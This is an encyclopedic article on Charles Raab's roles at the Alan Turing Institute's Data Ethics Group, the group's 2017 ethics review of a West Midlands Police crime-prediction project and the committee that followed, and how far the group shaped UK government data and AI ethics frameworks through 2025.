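# Charles Raab and the Alan Turing Institute's data ethics work

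## Raab's posts at the Turing and the purpose of the Data Ethics Group

Charles Raab is a political scientist at the University of Edinburgh who studies how governments and regulators protect privacy and limit surveillance. He joined the university's staff in 1964, held its Chair of Government from 1999 to 2007 and again from 2012 to 2015, and is now professor emeritus. His staff profile, *Professor Emeritus Charles Raab*, lists dozens of publications, including *The Governance of Privacy* (2003, second edition 2006), a book written with Colin Bennett about the policy instruments that countries use to protect personal information. In 2006 he also co-wrote a report on the "surveillance society" for the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, and he later advised a House of Lords committee during its inquiry into surveillance.

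The Alan Turing Institute is the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Five universities (Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, UCL and Warwick) and a public funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, created it in 2015, according to MACC Hub's *The Alan Turing Institute*. It is a charity based at the British Library in London and depends heavily on public money. Its remit originally covered only data science and later expanded to include AI.

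### A panel for data ethics

Data ethics is the study of the moral problems that arise when people collect, analyse and use data, including in AI systems. The institute held an early workshop to decide what data ethics research it should do. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at the Oxford Internet Institute, and Mariarosaria Taddeo wrote up the results in November 2016. They divided the field into three parts, which the Oxford Internet Institute's *What is data ethics?* (2016) sets out. The ethics of data covers how people generate, record and share data. The ethics of algorithms covers how AI and machine learning interpret data. The ethics of practices covers responsible innovation and the professional codes that should guide data scientists. Floridi and Taddeo wanted one broad ethical framework for all three parts instead of narrow or ad hoc fixes.

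The Turing announced its Data Ethics Group on 17 January 2017. According to *Luciano Floridi to Chair Alan Turing Institute Data Ethics Group* (Floridi, 2017), the group would drive the institute's research agenda in data ethics and work across the organisation to give advice on good ethical practice in data science. Its work would also include public events and workshops open to outsiders.

The second task is harder to define. The announcement did not give the Data Ethics Group power to approve or stop projects, or require anyone at the institute to seek or follow its advice. The group's influence would therefore have to come from the quality of its advice and the standing of its members. The Turing later had a separate research ethics committee, the Ethics Advisory Group, to review research proposals.

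Floridi took the chair. The other members were:

- Jonathan Cave, an economist at Warwick who also sat on the UK's Regulatory Policy Committee
- Jennifer Davis, of the Faculty of Law and the Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Law at Cambridge
- Phyllis Illari, a philosopher in UCL's department of science and technology studies
- Burkhard Schafer, professor of computational legal theory at Edinburgh
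- Raab, then a professorial fellow in politics and international relations at Edinburgh

All six members came from the institute's founding universities. The announcement described a panel with expertise in big data and algorithms as well as in ethics, law and social science, but none of the members held a post in a computer science or statistics department. They would presumably have relied on the colleagues they were appointed to advise when technical questions came up.

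The institute did not explain its choice of members, but Raab's earlier work suggests why it would include a political scientist. A philosopher can work out what a data scientist owes to the people in a dataset, and a lawyer can work out what the law already requires, but someone must also decide who will check, with what powers, and what happens to an organisation that ignores these obligations. Raab had spent much of his career on those questions. He had written about networks of privacy commissioners (2011) and the meaning of accountability (2012), which is an organisation's duty to explain and justify its conduct to someone able to question and judge it. He had also co-written a 2013 report for the Information Commissioner on privacy impact assessments, the structured studies of possible harm that an organisation makes before it uses a system. In Floridi and Taddeo's scheme, most of this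 work belongs to the ethics of practices, as does the group's advisory task.

The panel had another expert on regulation in Cave, whose committee scrutinised the evidence behind new government rules. But Raab also brought some scepticism about official ethics documents. In 2016 he and Roger Clarke had published an article titled "Inadequacies in the UK's Data Science Ethical Framework".

### Fellow and co-chair

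Raab held two further posts at the Turing, and the dates of both are uncertain. By October 2017 he was a Turing Fellow, an academic who keeps a university job while holding a research affiliation with the institute. His Edinburgh profile refers to the fellowship in the past tense. The profile mentions an award he received in 2024, so it was last updated that year or later.

A second Edinburgh page, *Turing Fellows*, conflicts with this by describing Raab as "currently" a fellow. The profile deserves more trust, because this page, from the university's data science and AI hub, the Bayes Centre, mixes old and new biographies. One entry describes a January 2024 appointment as recent, while another uses the present tense for Melissa Terras's 2018 to 2020 fellowship. Raab's entry looks like one of the old ones, because it still calls him a professorial fellow, his title before he became emeritus.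 His fellowship has therefore ended, but the year is unknown.

Floridi was still chair on 20 November 2018, when the government named him to the board of its new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The announcement, carried by WiredGov, lists "Chair of The Alan Turing Institute's Data Ethics Group" among his titles. Raab most likely became co-chair after that. An undated speaker biography from CPDP, a conference on privacy and data protection, lists him as both fellow and co-chair, so the two posts overlapped. It does not name the other chair.

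The most likely co-chair is David Leslie, an ethicist in the Turing's Public Policy Programme, which works with government. CogX's *David Leslie*, another undated speaker page, calls him "Chair of Data Ethics Group", with no "co-". The organisers may have shortened the title, or Leslie may have followed Floridi alone, with Raab joining later. The simplest explanation is that Leslie and Raab shared the chair at some point after November 2018, but that is an inference from two speaker biographies.

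Because of this uncertainty, readers cannot assume that a document by Leslie is the group's work, still less Raab's. Leslie worked in the programme that wrote most of the institute's guidance on AI in the public sector, while Raab remained an Edinburgh academic.

### PATH-AI

Leslie and Raab worked together on at least one research project, PATH-AI (privacy, agency and trust in human-AI ecosystems). It was a collaboration between the Turing, the University of Edinburgh and RIKEN, a large Japanese research institute. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) and the Japan Science and Technology Agency funded it. Leslie was principal investigator, according to the BMJ Research Forum's *David Leslie*, and Raab was a co-investigator.

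The project examined how three values that appear in nearly every statement of AI principles are connected in two very different cultures, those of Britain and Japan. Agency, the least familiar of the three, is roughly a person's capacity to make choices and act on them. The comparison was also meant to inform international work on AI ethics and regulation. It could help because, if British and Japanese people mean different things by "trust", their governments can sign the same principle without agreeing on much.

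*Privacy, agency and trust in human-AI ecosystems* (Wright, Leslie and colleagues, 2021) drew on interviews and surveys with 95 people in the UK and Japan. Some were members of the public, and the others were experts who worked either on putting AI and other data-heavy technologies into healthcare or on the ethics and governance of those technologies. Because the sample was split between two countries and between experts and the public, it is too small to estimate national opinion in either country. It is better suited to finding the range of meanings people attach to a word and the reasons they give. Raab then wrote a working paper on the healthcare side with James Wright and others, *Privacy, Agency and Trust in Data-Driven Healthcare Technologies: Views from the UK and Japan* (2023).

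Wright, Leslie, Raab, Fumi Kitagawa, Florian Ostmann and Morgan Briggs signed the interim report, and Raab's contribution cannot be separated from the others'. He also wrote his own post for the project's blog on a political scientist's question, whether multi-level governance, the study of how power is divided between local, national and international bodies, helps to explain responses to the COVID-19 pandemic. PATH-AI belonged to the three partner institutions and should not be counted as the Data Ethics Group's work, although two of its investigators also chaired the group at some point.

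### The turn to defence

In 2023 the Turing still counted ethics among its successes. Douglas Gurr, chair of its trustees, mentioned guidance on AI ethics and safety in the public sector as the first achievement in his foreword to the institute's strategy, published that March (Alan Turing Institute, 2023).

Two years later, in July 2025, Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, wrote to Gurr asking the institute to concentrate on defence, national security and "sovereign" AI, meaning capabilities under the country's own control. Kyle wrote that its other activity "would need to be reoriented to support this renewed focus", according to Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention*. The institute had already begun to overhaul itself, according to The Stack's *Turing Institute lines up with UK govs defence security and sovereignty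 AI*, but Kyle complained that it had not gone far enough.

Gurr and the chief executive, Jean Innes, replied on 15 August. According to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure*, they promised to "step up" defence work and continue with environment and healthcare. Innes resigned in September. In October the institute announced a new science programme with three areas: defence and national security, environment and sustainability, and health (Horton, 2025, *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities*). By then 78 research projects that did not fit the new direction had closed, finished or moved out of the institute.

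Ethics is not one of the three areas, and there had already been signs of trouble for the people who worked on it. On 3 September a member of the House of Lords asked the government about the possible closure of the Public Policy Programme, whose two co-directors had just left (Parallel Parliament, *Alan Turing Institute*, 2025). Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* reports that staff alleged their leaders had told them ministers had no interest in work on digital society and policy. One critic in the same article still wanted the Turing to be "the powerhouse for advising government on things like ethical regulation", but an August 2025 piece in UnHerd blamed the institute for losing itself in debates about ethics.

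The pressure continued in April 2026, when UKRI, which funds the institute, published a review that found its strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". The reviewers wanted a single mission centred on national resilience, security and defence. None of the five main recommendations in UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* mentions ethics, although one is to restore external scientific advice and scrutiny. On 30 November, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that reviewers saw "positive progress" on value for money.

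None of this is an announcement that the Turing has ended its ethics research. Some may continue inside the defence and health programmes without appearing in a list of mission areas. The Public Policy Programme still had web pages in 2026, but the most recent item on the Alan Turing Institute's *Public policy impacts*, about a children's manifesto on AI education, dates from February 2025. A job advertisement of October 2026 in the Alan Turing Institute's *Vacancy Search Results* lists the mission areas as environment, sustainability, defence and national security, and fundamental AI research.

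### Whether the group still meets

The Data Ethics Group may have shrunk well before any of this. In slides from June 2020, the Alan Turing Institute (2020) listed it as a topic group, alongside topology and geometry, mental health and natural language processing. A slide is weak evidence, but this is an odd way to list a body that leads a field of research and advises the whole institute. The UK Statistics Authority's *Annex A Landscape Review Table* (2021), a survey of ethics provision across organisations, names the Ethics Advisory Group in its entry for the Turing. Ismael Kherroubi Garcia, who used to manage that group, describes it as the research ethics committee.

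The best evidence that the Data Ethics Group still exists is Raab's University of Edinburgh profile, which lists him in the present tense as its co-chair. Someone has updated the profile without changing that entry. The older copy puts Raab on the Home Office's Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group, and the newer one puts him on the Home Office's Science and Technology Ethics Advisory Committee. In both copies, the co-chairmanship follows immediately in the same sentence, with identical wording.

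The post may still exist, but it seems more likely that the group lapsed quietly and nobody thought to change the line about the post. The group has no known meeting, report or event from 2025 or 2026, and the institute has dropped much of the work that such a panel would advise on. If the group has ended, the Turing does not appear to have announced it.

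## The 2017 ethics report on police data analysis

Six months after the Turing announced the Data Ethics Group, four of its six members finished a review of a police plan to predict crime. *Ethics Advisory Report for West Midlands Police* (Raab, Cave and colleagues, 2017) examined the National Analytics Solution, a proposed system for analysing the records of many police forces together. West Midlands Police led the project and commissioned the review. Raab had co-written reports for public bodies before, but he signed this one as a member of the group.

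Raab, Jonathan Cave, Jennifer Davis and Burkhard Schafer wrote for the group. Neil Brown, Bryan Edwards and Jennifer Housego wrote for the Independent Digital Ethics Panel for Policing (IDEPP), a multidisciplinary panel of experts that advised on the use of data in police investigations. The group's two philosophers, Luciano Floridi and Phyllis Illari, did not sign the report. Raab's name comes first and the group's other three signatories follow alphabetically, which suggests that he led their side of the work.

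The authors could judge the idea and the police's reasons for it, but they saw only a redacted proposal, not a working system.

### What the police wanted to build

The National Analytics Solution began as a consortium of law enforcement bodies with a high-level design. Its stated aims were to prevent harm, reduce crime and protect vulnerable people. It later became the National Data Analytics Solution (NDAS). In the *Ethics Committee Briefing Note* (2019), NDAS staff argued that one central team should analyse data for all police forces, because the forces hold vast amounts of digital data but arguably lack the technology to use it well.

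The police had already run a pilot involving 32 indicators and a list of 200 "influencers". The label suggests people thought to draw others into crime.

New Scientist's *UK police wants AI to stop violent crime before it happens* described the system more fully in November 2018. Eight other forces were taking part by then, including London's Metropolitan Police. The system was meant to estimate a person's risk of committing or falling victim to gun or knife crime, or of falling victim to modern slavery. Grace (2021), in *'Algorithmic Impropriety' in UK Policing Contexts*, quotes the magazine's account of how it worked. The team pooled local and national police databases, including crime logs and stop-and-search records. About 5 million people were identifiable in the data. Software then found nearly 1,400 features that could help predict crime, of which about 30 were especially powerful.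 Finally, the system would look for people already known to the police whose records resembled those of past violent offenders at an earlier stage, and give each a risk score. The Home Office paid £2 million for the work.

Two of the powerful indicators show why the plan needed an ethics review. One was the number of crimes a person had committed with others. The other was the number committed by people in their social group, so someone's score could rise because of what their friends had done.

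### The objections and the police reply

The authors thought the proposal's ethical principles were thinly developed. They also raised specific concerns about surveillance, the presumption of innocence, inaccurate prediction and the movement of policing into social policy.

The surveillance problem arises because a system that learns from 5 million people must process the records of many who will never be violent. A stop-and-search record shows only that an officer stopped someone.

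The presumption of innocence is harder to apply because nobody is on trial. A risk score does not accuse anyone of a crime, but it singles a person out for police attention over something they have not done. It is difficult to see how they could rebut it, because the score is about the next two years and an alibi can only cover the past. The police could answer that people flagged by the system would be offered help, such as counselling. That is a good answer as long as people are free to refuse the help and the score does not reach an officer who is deciding whom to stop.

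Predictions can be inaccurate partly because the thing being predicted is rare. Grace borrows an example in which an airport security check wrongly flags one innocent passenger in 100,000 and misses one terrorist in 10,000, and 50 of the 50 million people who use Heathrow each year are terrorists. The check will almost certainly catch all 50, but it will also detain about 500 innocent people, so fewer than a tenth of those detained will be terrorists. Serious violence is much more common than terrorism, but the same effect applies whenever a system searches a large population for something rare.

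The fourth objection is closest to Raab's own field. If the police predict who will become violent and intervene early, other public bodies have to join in, and police data starts to shape work that used to belong to those bodies. The report called this a "significant change with profound ethical, institutional and policy implications".

The project team published a reply in which, Grace reports, it promised data protection impact assessments, reviews of whether each pilot phase was proportionate, and scrutiny by an independent ethics panel. These are reasonable answers to most of the criticism. An impact assessment would make the team set out the risks to the people in the data, a proportionality review would make it weigh the intrusion against the benefit, and a panel could develop the thin principles case by case. But none of these measures deals with the fourth objection, because they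 check whether a particular tool is acceptable, and the authors had also asked whether early intervention should be built around police predictions at all.

The team argued for going ahead, writing that to "fail to take the opportunity that technology offers" would be to fail the public and misuse the money they provide for policing. This argument has some merit, since a force that ignores a warning in its own records may leave a victim unprotected. But it depends on the technology working, which nobody had shown in 2017.

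Raab was still making that point four years later, when he gave evidence in a personal capacity to the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee's inquiry *New technologies and the application of the law* on 22 June 2021. He told peers that he was a Turing Fellow and co-chair of the Data Ethics Group. He said there was little research evidence for the claimed successes of such tools, and equally little systematic evidence for their alleged injustices. Much of the research came from American cities and might not apply in Britain. He also wanted to know which alternatives the tools outperformed, since an alternative might be cheaper, less intrusive or more just. His position is more cautious than most critics' of predictive policing, and it is equally awkward for the police, who were asking for money and data.

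Nesta, a British innovation foundation, published a defence of the project by a writer with a background in policing. The writer pointed out that the NDAS team had excluded anything related to ethnicity and was considering removing geography too, and gave the police deserved credit for approaching the Data Ethics Group themselves. But removing the ethnicity field still leaves information about ethnicity in the data. If officers stop or arrest members of one group more often, that group's records will be longer, and the software will learn from the length of the record. Sylvie Delacroix, a law professor who gave evidence alongside Raab, similarly said that such systems often use arrests as a stand-in for crimes, and that arrests are racially skewed.

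### Why the report has two dates

The Turing's catalogue lists the report under 28 July 2017, but according to the summary on the same page, the group delivered it in 2018. Nesta dates even the first approach to the group to 2018. The authors almost certainly finished the report on the earlier date, because Grace cites both the report and the police reply as documents from 2017.

The later date is probably the publication date. The web addresses of the report and the reply both contain "2018-11", and the Oxford Internet Institute dates the New Scientist story to 26 November 2018. If so, the public waited about sixteen months to read the advice. By then the software had gone through the records, and West Midlands Police had four months left to produce a prototype. Unlike outsiders, the police could use the criticism while the design could still change.

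### Whether two independent bodies took part

Raab also co-chaired IDEPP. His University of Edinburgh profile and the Home Office's *Member biographies* for the Biometrics & Forensic Ethics Group both mention this in the past tense, without dates. Giles Herdale, another member of that group, helped set up IDEPP in 2014 and co-chaired it from 2018 to 2020. Raab may have served alongside Herdale, in which case his term could have started after the report, or he may have served earlier.

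If Raab was already co-chair in July 2017, he helped to lead one of the two panels while signing for the other, and it would be misleading to present them as fully separate. The overlap matters less, though, because the panels wrote one joint report rather than two separate reviews.

The panel's independence from the police is open to question. West Midlands Police chose the reviewers, and Herdale was running a digital investigation programme for the National Police Chiefs' Council while IDEPP was starting up. According to the Turing's summary, the force welcomed the review as "impartial", but a client's praise is weak evidence of independence. The panel's criticisms are better evidence, because a panel that wanted to please the police would probably not have raised the presumption of innocence.

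### The standing ethics committee

In late 2018 and early 2019 West Midlands Police and the area's Police and Crime Commissioner, the elected official who holds the force to account, set up a permanent committee to review data projects. It was the first of its kind in UK policing. From its timing, the committee appears to be the panel that the project team had promised, and Grace, who was its vice-chair, describes the promise first and then the committee.

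The committee's own documents suggest a less direct link. The West Midlands Police Ethics Committee's *Terms of Reference* (2019) made it responsible for advising the chief constable and the commissioner on the work of the Data Analytics Lab, the force's in-house team. NDAS was a separate, national project, which the committee reviewed by agreement. Marion Oswald, who chaired the committee, writes in *A three-pillar approach to achieving trustworthy and accountable use of AI* (2022) that Tom McNeil, an adviser to the commissioner, wrote the terms after a long consultation and a comparison of several ethics bodies. She says he took much of the model from the National Statistician's Data Ethics Advisory Committee, and she does not trace the terms to the Turing report.

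The 2017 report may well have made it harder for the force to go ahead without some kind of panel. In its summary, the Turing goes further, describing the police as "actively drawing on" the advice as they developed their approach to ethical governance. But this is the adviser's account of its own influence, and it names no change the police made as a result.

The National Data Analytics Solution (2020) gave the committee a paper in March 2020 that makes the claim harder to accept. It proposed an approach to developing an ethical framework, citing the lack of national guidance and standards for police data analysis. The 2017 report had criticised the project's ethical principles as thin, and nearly three years later the team was still explaining how it planned to write a framework.

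The committee had no power to demand information, start an investigation or check whether the police had followed its recommendations. As Oswald puts it, "It can only review what is given to it." The chief constable was free to reject the committee's advice, although Grace notes that ignoring it altogether might be unlawful.

Even so, the committee could slow a project down. Its first case was a tool from the Data Analytics Lab that would score more than 8,000 people as likely "high harm" offenders, using records of nearly half a million people going back up to 20 years. The committee liked the lab's decision to favour a model that produced fewer false alarms, even though it would miss more people who were dangerous. But it held the tool back until the lab explained how it would guard against ethnic bias and whether it was using arrest records. The lab later said that it scored only people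 who had been charged or convicted, though police intelligence about them could also go into the model.

### The violence model

Four of the eighteen projects that the committee reviewed between April 2019 and September 2020 came from NDAS. The most controversial was a model called Most Serious Violence, which was close to what the 2017 authors had worried about. The NDAS team presented it in November 2019, according to the West Midlands Police Ethics Committee's *Minutes and Advice* (2019). The model scored people's risk of committing a violent crime with a gun or knife within two years. It used data from the West Midlands and West Yorkshire forces and made predictions for those areas. People from the Information Commissioner's Office and from Accenture, the consultancy working on NDAS, attended as observers.

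In July 2020 the committee advised that the model should not go ahead. According to Oswald, this was mainly because the model was not statistically valid enough and there were too few safeguards against coercive treatment of the people it flagged. Figures that NDAS submitted that month put the model's precision at 38% at best, meaning that at least 62 of every 100 people it flagged would not go on to commit the predicted crime.

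Few people commit a serious gun or knife crime in any two years, so a list on which 38% go on to do so would still be far better than one drawn at random. That might be accurate enough for offering counselling, since a mistaken offer does little harm. It is not accurate enough for stopping or searching people, and the committee was not satisfied that the police would use the list only for counselling. Its two reasons are therefore linked, because how accurate a score needs to be depends on what officers may do with it.

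The 2017 report was right to raise the problem of inaccurate prediction, but that does not mean it stopped the model. The committee had measured results from a working model, which the report's authors never had, and it could have reached its conclusion without reading the report.

The committee let a modern slavery model from the National Data Analytics Solution (NDAS) proceed with minor changes, so it was not against NDAS as such. In a July 2020 update, the NDAS team thanked the committee for its advice on the model, which included ensuring that the tool supported human decisions instead of replacing them and that users knew how often it could be wrong.

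NDAS continued to work on violent crime after the committee stopped one of its proposals. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Advice relating to Ethics Committee Briefing Notes* (2021) contains a lawyer's opinion on an NDAS project in that area, covering human rights, necessity and proportionality. This may have been a new project or a revised version of the old one.

### The committee's record and the tools now in use

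Most of what outsiders know about the committee's performance comes from its own members. Oswald was its founding chair and Grace its vice-chair. Oswald also led the largest study of it, *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024). Claire Paterson-Young had belonged to the committee too, and the West Midlands Police Ethics Committee's *EC Minutes* (2019) record her apologies for missing a meeting in July 2019.

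The study drew on 26 interviews. Oswald and colleagues concluded that reviewers must consider the police's duty to keep the public safe as well as the risks to privacy, fair trials and free expression. They warned other forces to expect ambiguity, because questions such as whether it is proportionate to use data about suspects often have no clear answer. This is sensible advice from people who know the work well, but the study is not an independent test of whether the committee improved policing. Oswald had admitted in 2022 that she could be seen as too close to the committee and too supportive of it. That makes her account of its weaknesses more persuasive, especially her statement that it had not yet been able to monitor any tool in live use.

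West Midlands Police disclosed in December 2025 that it was still using predictive software, with four machine learning models in use. One estimates the relative likelihood of knife crime that injures young people in each square kilometre of the force's area over the next four weeks. The force uses these estimates to decide where to send patrols. Another model deals with vehicle theft.

The knife crime model scores places rather than people, so it avoids marking out an individual for a crime that has not happened. But residents of a high-scoring square may see more officers regardless of what they have done, and the committee had warned that earlier maps of this kind could stigmatise whole communities.

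The West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel now does the committee's work, and also reviews large language models and general policing strategy. In its 2024/25 annual report, the panel questioned the accuracy of an algorithm for stalking cases and was concerned that the algorithm came close to predictive policing.

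## How far the group influenced UK public-sector guidance

The police report was advice to a single client. Guidance for the whole public sector reaches far more people, and the Turing helped to write a good deal of it between 2019 and 2025. Because the institute had other staff working on ethics, the Data Ethics Group deserves credit only for documents that its members wrote on its behalf, that acknowledge the group, or that draw on its work. A document's official status also matters, because civil servants can ignore a research institute's advice more easily than the government's own.

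### The framework that Raab criticised

Matt Hancock, then Minister for the Cabinet Office, launched the department's *Data Science Ethical Framework* (2016) on 19 May 2016. Officials had held roundtables with academics, campaigners and companies, and had studied how government data scientists made ethical decisions. They had also commissioned a public dialogue with workshops, a survey and an online quiz, according to Open Policy Making's *Data dilemmas* (2016). The technology trade body techUK attended the launch and later listed the framework's six principles. They included starting with a clear user need and public benefit, and using data and tools with "the minimum intrusion necessary".

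The Cabinet Office called the framework a first version and asked experts and the public to help improve it. Raab and Roger Clarke, an Australian specialist in privacy and data surveillance, in effect responded later that year with an article on its "inadequacies" in the *European Data Protection Law Review*. The Data Ethics Group did not yet exist, so any effect the article had should be credited to Raab and Clarke rather than to the group.

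The framework's later revision is poor evidence of the article's influence, because the government had promised changes before Raab and Clarke published their article. In November 2017, the Government Digital Service's *Updating the Data Science Ethical Framework* already described the 2016 text as a beta. UKAuthority, a news site on public-sector technology, reported that the Data Ethics Framework replaced it in June 2018, with seven principles and a workbook in which teams could record their ethical decisions. The workbook improved accountability, since reviewers can question a decision more easily when it is written down, but anyone who attended a roundtable could have suggested it.

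The next revision, in September 2020, started from a survey of government data practitioners, which showed that few people in government knew the framework existed, according to *Updating the Government Data Ethics Framework* (2020), a post on the official Data in government blog. The team then held day-long workshops in which officials, academics, campaigners and people from industry applied the framework to a fictional policy problem and discussed whether the framework should be compulsory. The team sorted the comments into themes, redrafted the text and tested it with five focus groups.

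The 2020 version had three overarching principles: transparency, accountability and fairness. According to the Central Digital and Data Office's *Developing frameworks and tools to support responsible data and AI use* (2025), it also had five actions below these principles. Teams were to establish who needed the project and how the public would benefit, involve people with different kinds of expertise, obey the law, look for weaknesses in their data, and consider the project's wider implications for policy.

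The prominence of privacy, the subject Raab has written about most, varied across these documents. The 2016 framework included a principle of minimum intrusion. In 2020, neither the three principles nor the five actions named privacy, although obeying the law includes obeying data protection law. Privacy became a separate principle only in December 2025.

### Raab's comments on the 2020 draft

Raab's one documented contribution to the framework was his feedback on the draft of the third version in 2020. In its post on Data in government, the 2020 team thanked everyone who had attended a workshop or focus group or answered the survey, but Raab was the only outside contributor it thanked by name, for his "thoughtful and extensive feedback". He had publicly criticised the first version four years earlier.

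This is the best evidence, though limited, that anyone from the group influenced national guidance. The post does not mention the Turing or the group, and it identifies Raab only as a professor. He may have commented as co-chair, as an Edinburgh academic or as a known critic. The team does not identify anything it changed because of him. It says the three principles and the order of the actions came out of the workshops and focus groups, so his comments on the draft more likely affected wording and emphasis than the basic design.

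Raab may also have doubted the value of another list of principles. In *Information Privacy, Impact Assessment, and the Place of Ethics* (Raab, March 2020), he had described "a rush to define principles and frameworks" for data-intensive technology.

### Leslie's 2019 guide

The Turing's best-known contribution to public-sector guidance is David Leslie's *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019). Leslie wrote the guide for officials who run AI projects and designed it to supplement the government's Data Ethics Framework. Its three layers move from the abstract to the practical.

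The top layer is a set of four values: respect, connect, care and protect. Leslie drew them mainly from bioethics, which aims to protect individuals from harm, and from human rights, which set out what every person is owed. Respect, for instance, includes safeguarding people's ability to make free and informed decisions about their own lives. Teams use the values at the start of a project to judge whether it is ethically permissible.

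The second layer covers how the team builds the system, and its principles are fairness, accountability, sustainability and transparency. Leslie divides fairness into four parts (data, design, outcome and implementation), because a team can train a model on representative data and still use its results unfairly. Sustainability is broader here than its environmental sense and includes technical safety and an assessment of how the system affects people.

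The last layer is a governance process that applies the values and principles at each stage of the work, from framing the problem to reassessing the system in use. It is meant to let the team justify both how it built the system and the decisions the system produces. Leslie wanted the process to be proportionate to the risk, since a spam filter raises fewer ethical problems than software that detects cancer in blood samples.

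Raab would probably agree with much of this. Accountability is one of the principles, and Leslie explains that AI makes it difficult because so many people design, supply and operate a system that it can be hard to say who is responsible when it harms someone. But accountability was also in the government's 2016 framework, and it is too common a principle to trace to one scholar.

The guide's credits suggest that the group was not involved. Leslie is the sole named author, and he states that the work "was supported exclusively by the Turing's Public Policy Programme". The contents list has no acknowledgements section, where a member of the group might have been named. "Supported" probably refers to money and staff time, so the sentence does not rule out a conversation with Raab or comments on a draft. Leslie may already have been chairing the group when the guide came out, but he published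 it as the programme's work.

### The guidance that followed

*Explaining decisions made with AI* (2020) covers part of the same problem, which is what an organisation should tell a person about a decision that AI made or helped to make. The Alan Turing Institute credits it jointly to the Public Policy Programme and the Information Commissioner's Office. The guidance has more weight than Leslie's because the Commissioner enforces data protection law, which gives organisations good reason to follow it. Raab had links to both partners, but the institute does not name him or the group in its credit.

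Leslie also promised in the guide, on behalf of the Public Policy Programme, a workbook with case studies and exercises. Five years later, in 2024, the institute developed that plan into a series of workbooks, *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice*. This again suggests that the work originated in the programme.

### The guidance now in force

The government issued the current official guidance, the *Data and AI Ethics Framework*, on 18 December 2025 to succeed the 2020 version. It applies to any public-sector project that uses data, AI or automated decisions. It keeps the principles of transparency, accountability and fairness, and adds privacy, safety, societal impact and environmental sustainability. Its separate self-assessment tool is a more developed form of the 2020 scoring system.

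Most of the framework is advice. It uses "must" mainly where the law already imposes a duty or another government rule applies. One such rule requires central departments, and public bodies that deal directly with the public, to publish records of the algorithmic tools they use in making decisions. Independent review, the safeguard closest to the group's own work, is only recommended, and only "where appropriate".

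The Turing clearly influenced this version. The government team collected feedback from more than 100 users and worked with outside experts. Data in government's *Building trust in data and AI* (2025) names the institute as one of those experts. The framework refers readers to Leslie's 2019 guide and to *AI Safety in Practice* for principles of AI safety. It lists *Explaining decisions made with AI* among its further resources and recommends the institute's advice on consulting the people a project affects.

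The *Data and AI Ethics Framework* also keeps some of the 2019 guide's structure. Like Leslie's guide, it separates transparency about process (how a team designed and ran the system) from transparency about outcomes (why the system reached a particular result). It sets the same four technical goals for safety, in the same order: accuracy, reliability, security and robustness. Other writers use these terms, so the wording alone would prove little, but together with the direct references it makes a strong case that Leslie's guide shaped the official text.

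Leslie also warmly endorsed the framework for its launch, predicting a "profound and lasting impact", though he was hardly a neutral judge because it recommends his own work. In 2025, a Data in government post quoted him as the institute's director of ethics and responsible innovation research. Neither the post nor the framework mentions Raab or the Data Ethics Group.

Civil servants also have the AI Playbook, published in February 2025, and an online collection of guidance and case studies, which opened that May. The Government Digital Service's *Guidance for AI adoption* describes plans for a Responsible AI Advisory Panel of experts from outside government, due to first meet in March 2026. The panel would serve the government in roughly the way the Turing had set up the group to serve the institute.

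### Raab's seats on government panels

Raab has had a more direct route to ministers through the Home Office. He joined its Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group, an unpaid panel of experts, in September 2019 and later began a second three-year term, according to the group's *Three existing BFEG committee members are reappointed*. The panel advises on subjects such as DNA, fingerprints, facial recognition, large datasets and AI. It has since been renamed the Science and Technology Ethics Advisory Committee because the old name no longer covered the range of its work, according to *Home Office ethics committee renamed to reflect broader focus*.

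The panel's reports do not identify who argued for what. In an annual report covering July 2022 to March 2024, the Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group (2025) published general recommendations for data science projects, including advice on data protection impact assessments. The law requires these assessments when a use of personal data is likely to put people at high risk. The panel advised officials to complete them before committing resources, have someone independent review them, and extend them to ethical and equality issues as well as legal ones. Raab had been writing about impact assessments for a decade and may well have pressed for this advice, but the panel also included lawyers and other data specialists who could have done so.

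The panel had been planning a public report on automated classification since at least March 2020, but decided its draft was too general to be worth publishing. It eventually put a broader list of recommendations in an appendix.

The panel's AI Charter was less successful. The panel sent it to the Home Office in July 2023, along with 19 recommendations on a process for sorting AI tools by risk. The charter was designed for immediate use by officials assessing the risks of AI tools. The officials responsible for the panel asked it not to publish the charter while the department worked on its own AI policy, and the panel agreed. Six months later, the Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group's *A national advisory body for ethics in policing* (2024) stated that the panel did not need the Home Office's approval to publish its work, which was formally true. The panel may also have been right to wait,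 since the charter would do more good if the department adopted it than if the department resented it. But waiting meant that the public could not compare the department's conduct with the charter.

The same 2024 document addresses a problem that the West Midlands committee had faced alone. Most of the 43 police forces in England and Wales had ethics committees, but people inside the force chaired nearly half of those in one survey. A representative of the National Police Chiefs' Council said that such committees usually lacked the expertise to assess new technology. The panel offered to act as a national adviser, starting with a one-year pilot in April 2024. The idea came from a recommendation by the House of Lords committee to which Raab had given evidence in 2021. He was also a member of the panel when it made the offer, but neither role shows that the proposal was his.

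By the end of March 2024 the pilot had not begun. The panel had reviewed only one test case, a possible AI tool for a local police force, and the chiefs' council had taken over oversight of the plan.

Advice of this kind can matter even when few people read it, perhaps because some of them are in a position to use it. The panel's updated ethical principles, published in March 2023, received 198 views online in their first year, but the College of Policing used them in designing its own principles for data ethics.

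Raab's Scottish posts are less well documented. His University of Edinburgh profile describes him as a member of Police Scotland's Independent Ethics Advisory Panel and a former member of two Scottish Government bodies, an expert group on digital identity and the National Digital Ethics Expert Group. It gives no dates for these roles and attributes no specific advice to him. The profile uses the present tense for both his police panel membership and his co-chairmanship of the Turing group, but this is weak evidence that he still holds either position.

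### Who deserves the credit

Leslie and the Public Policy Programme have the strongest claim to have influenced the national guidance, because the framework now in force recommends their work by name. Raab has a smaller claim, based on his comments on the 2020 draft and his part in the Home Office panel's advice.

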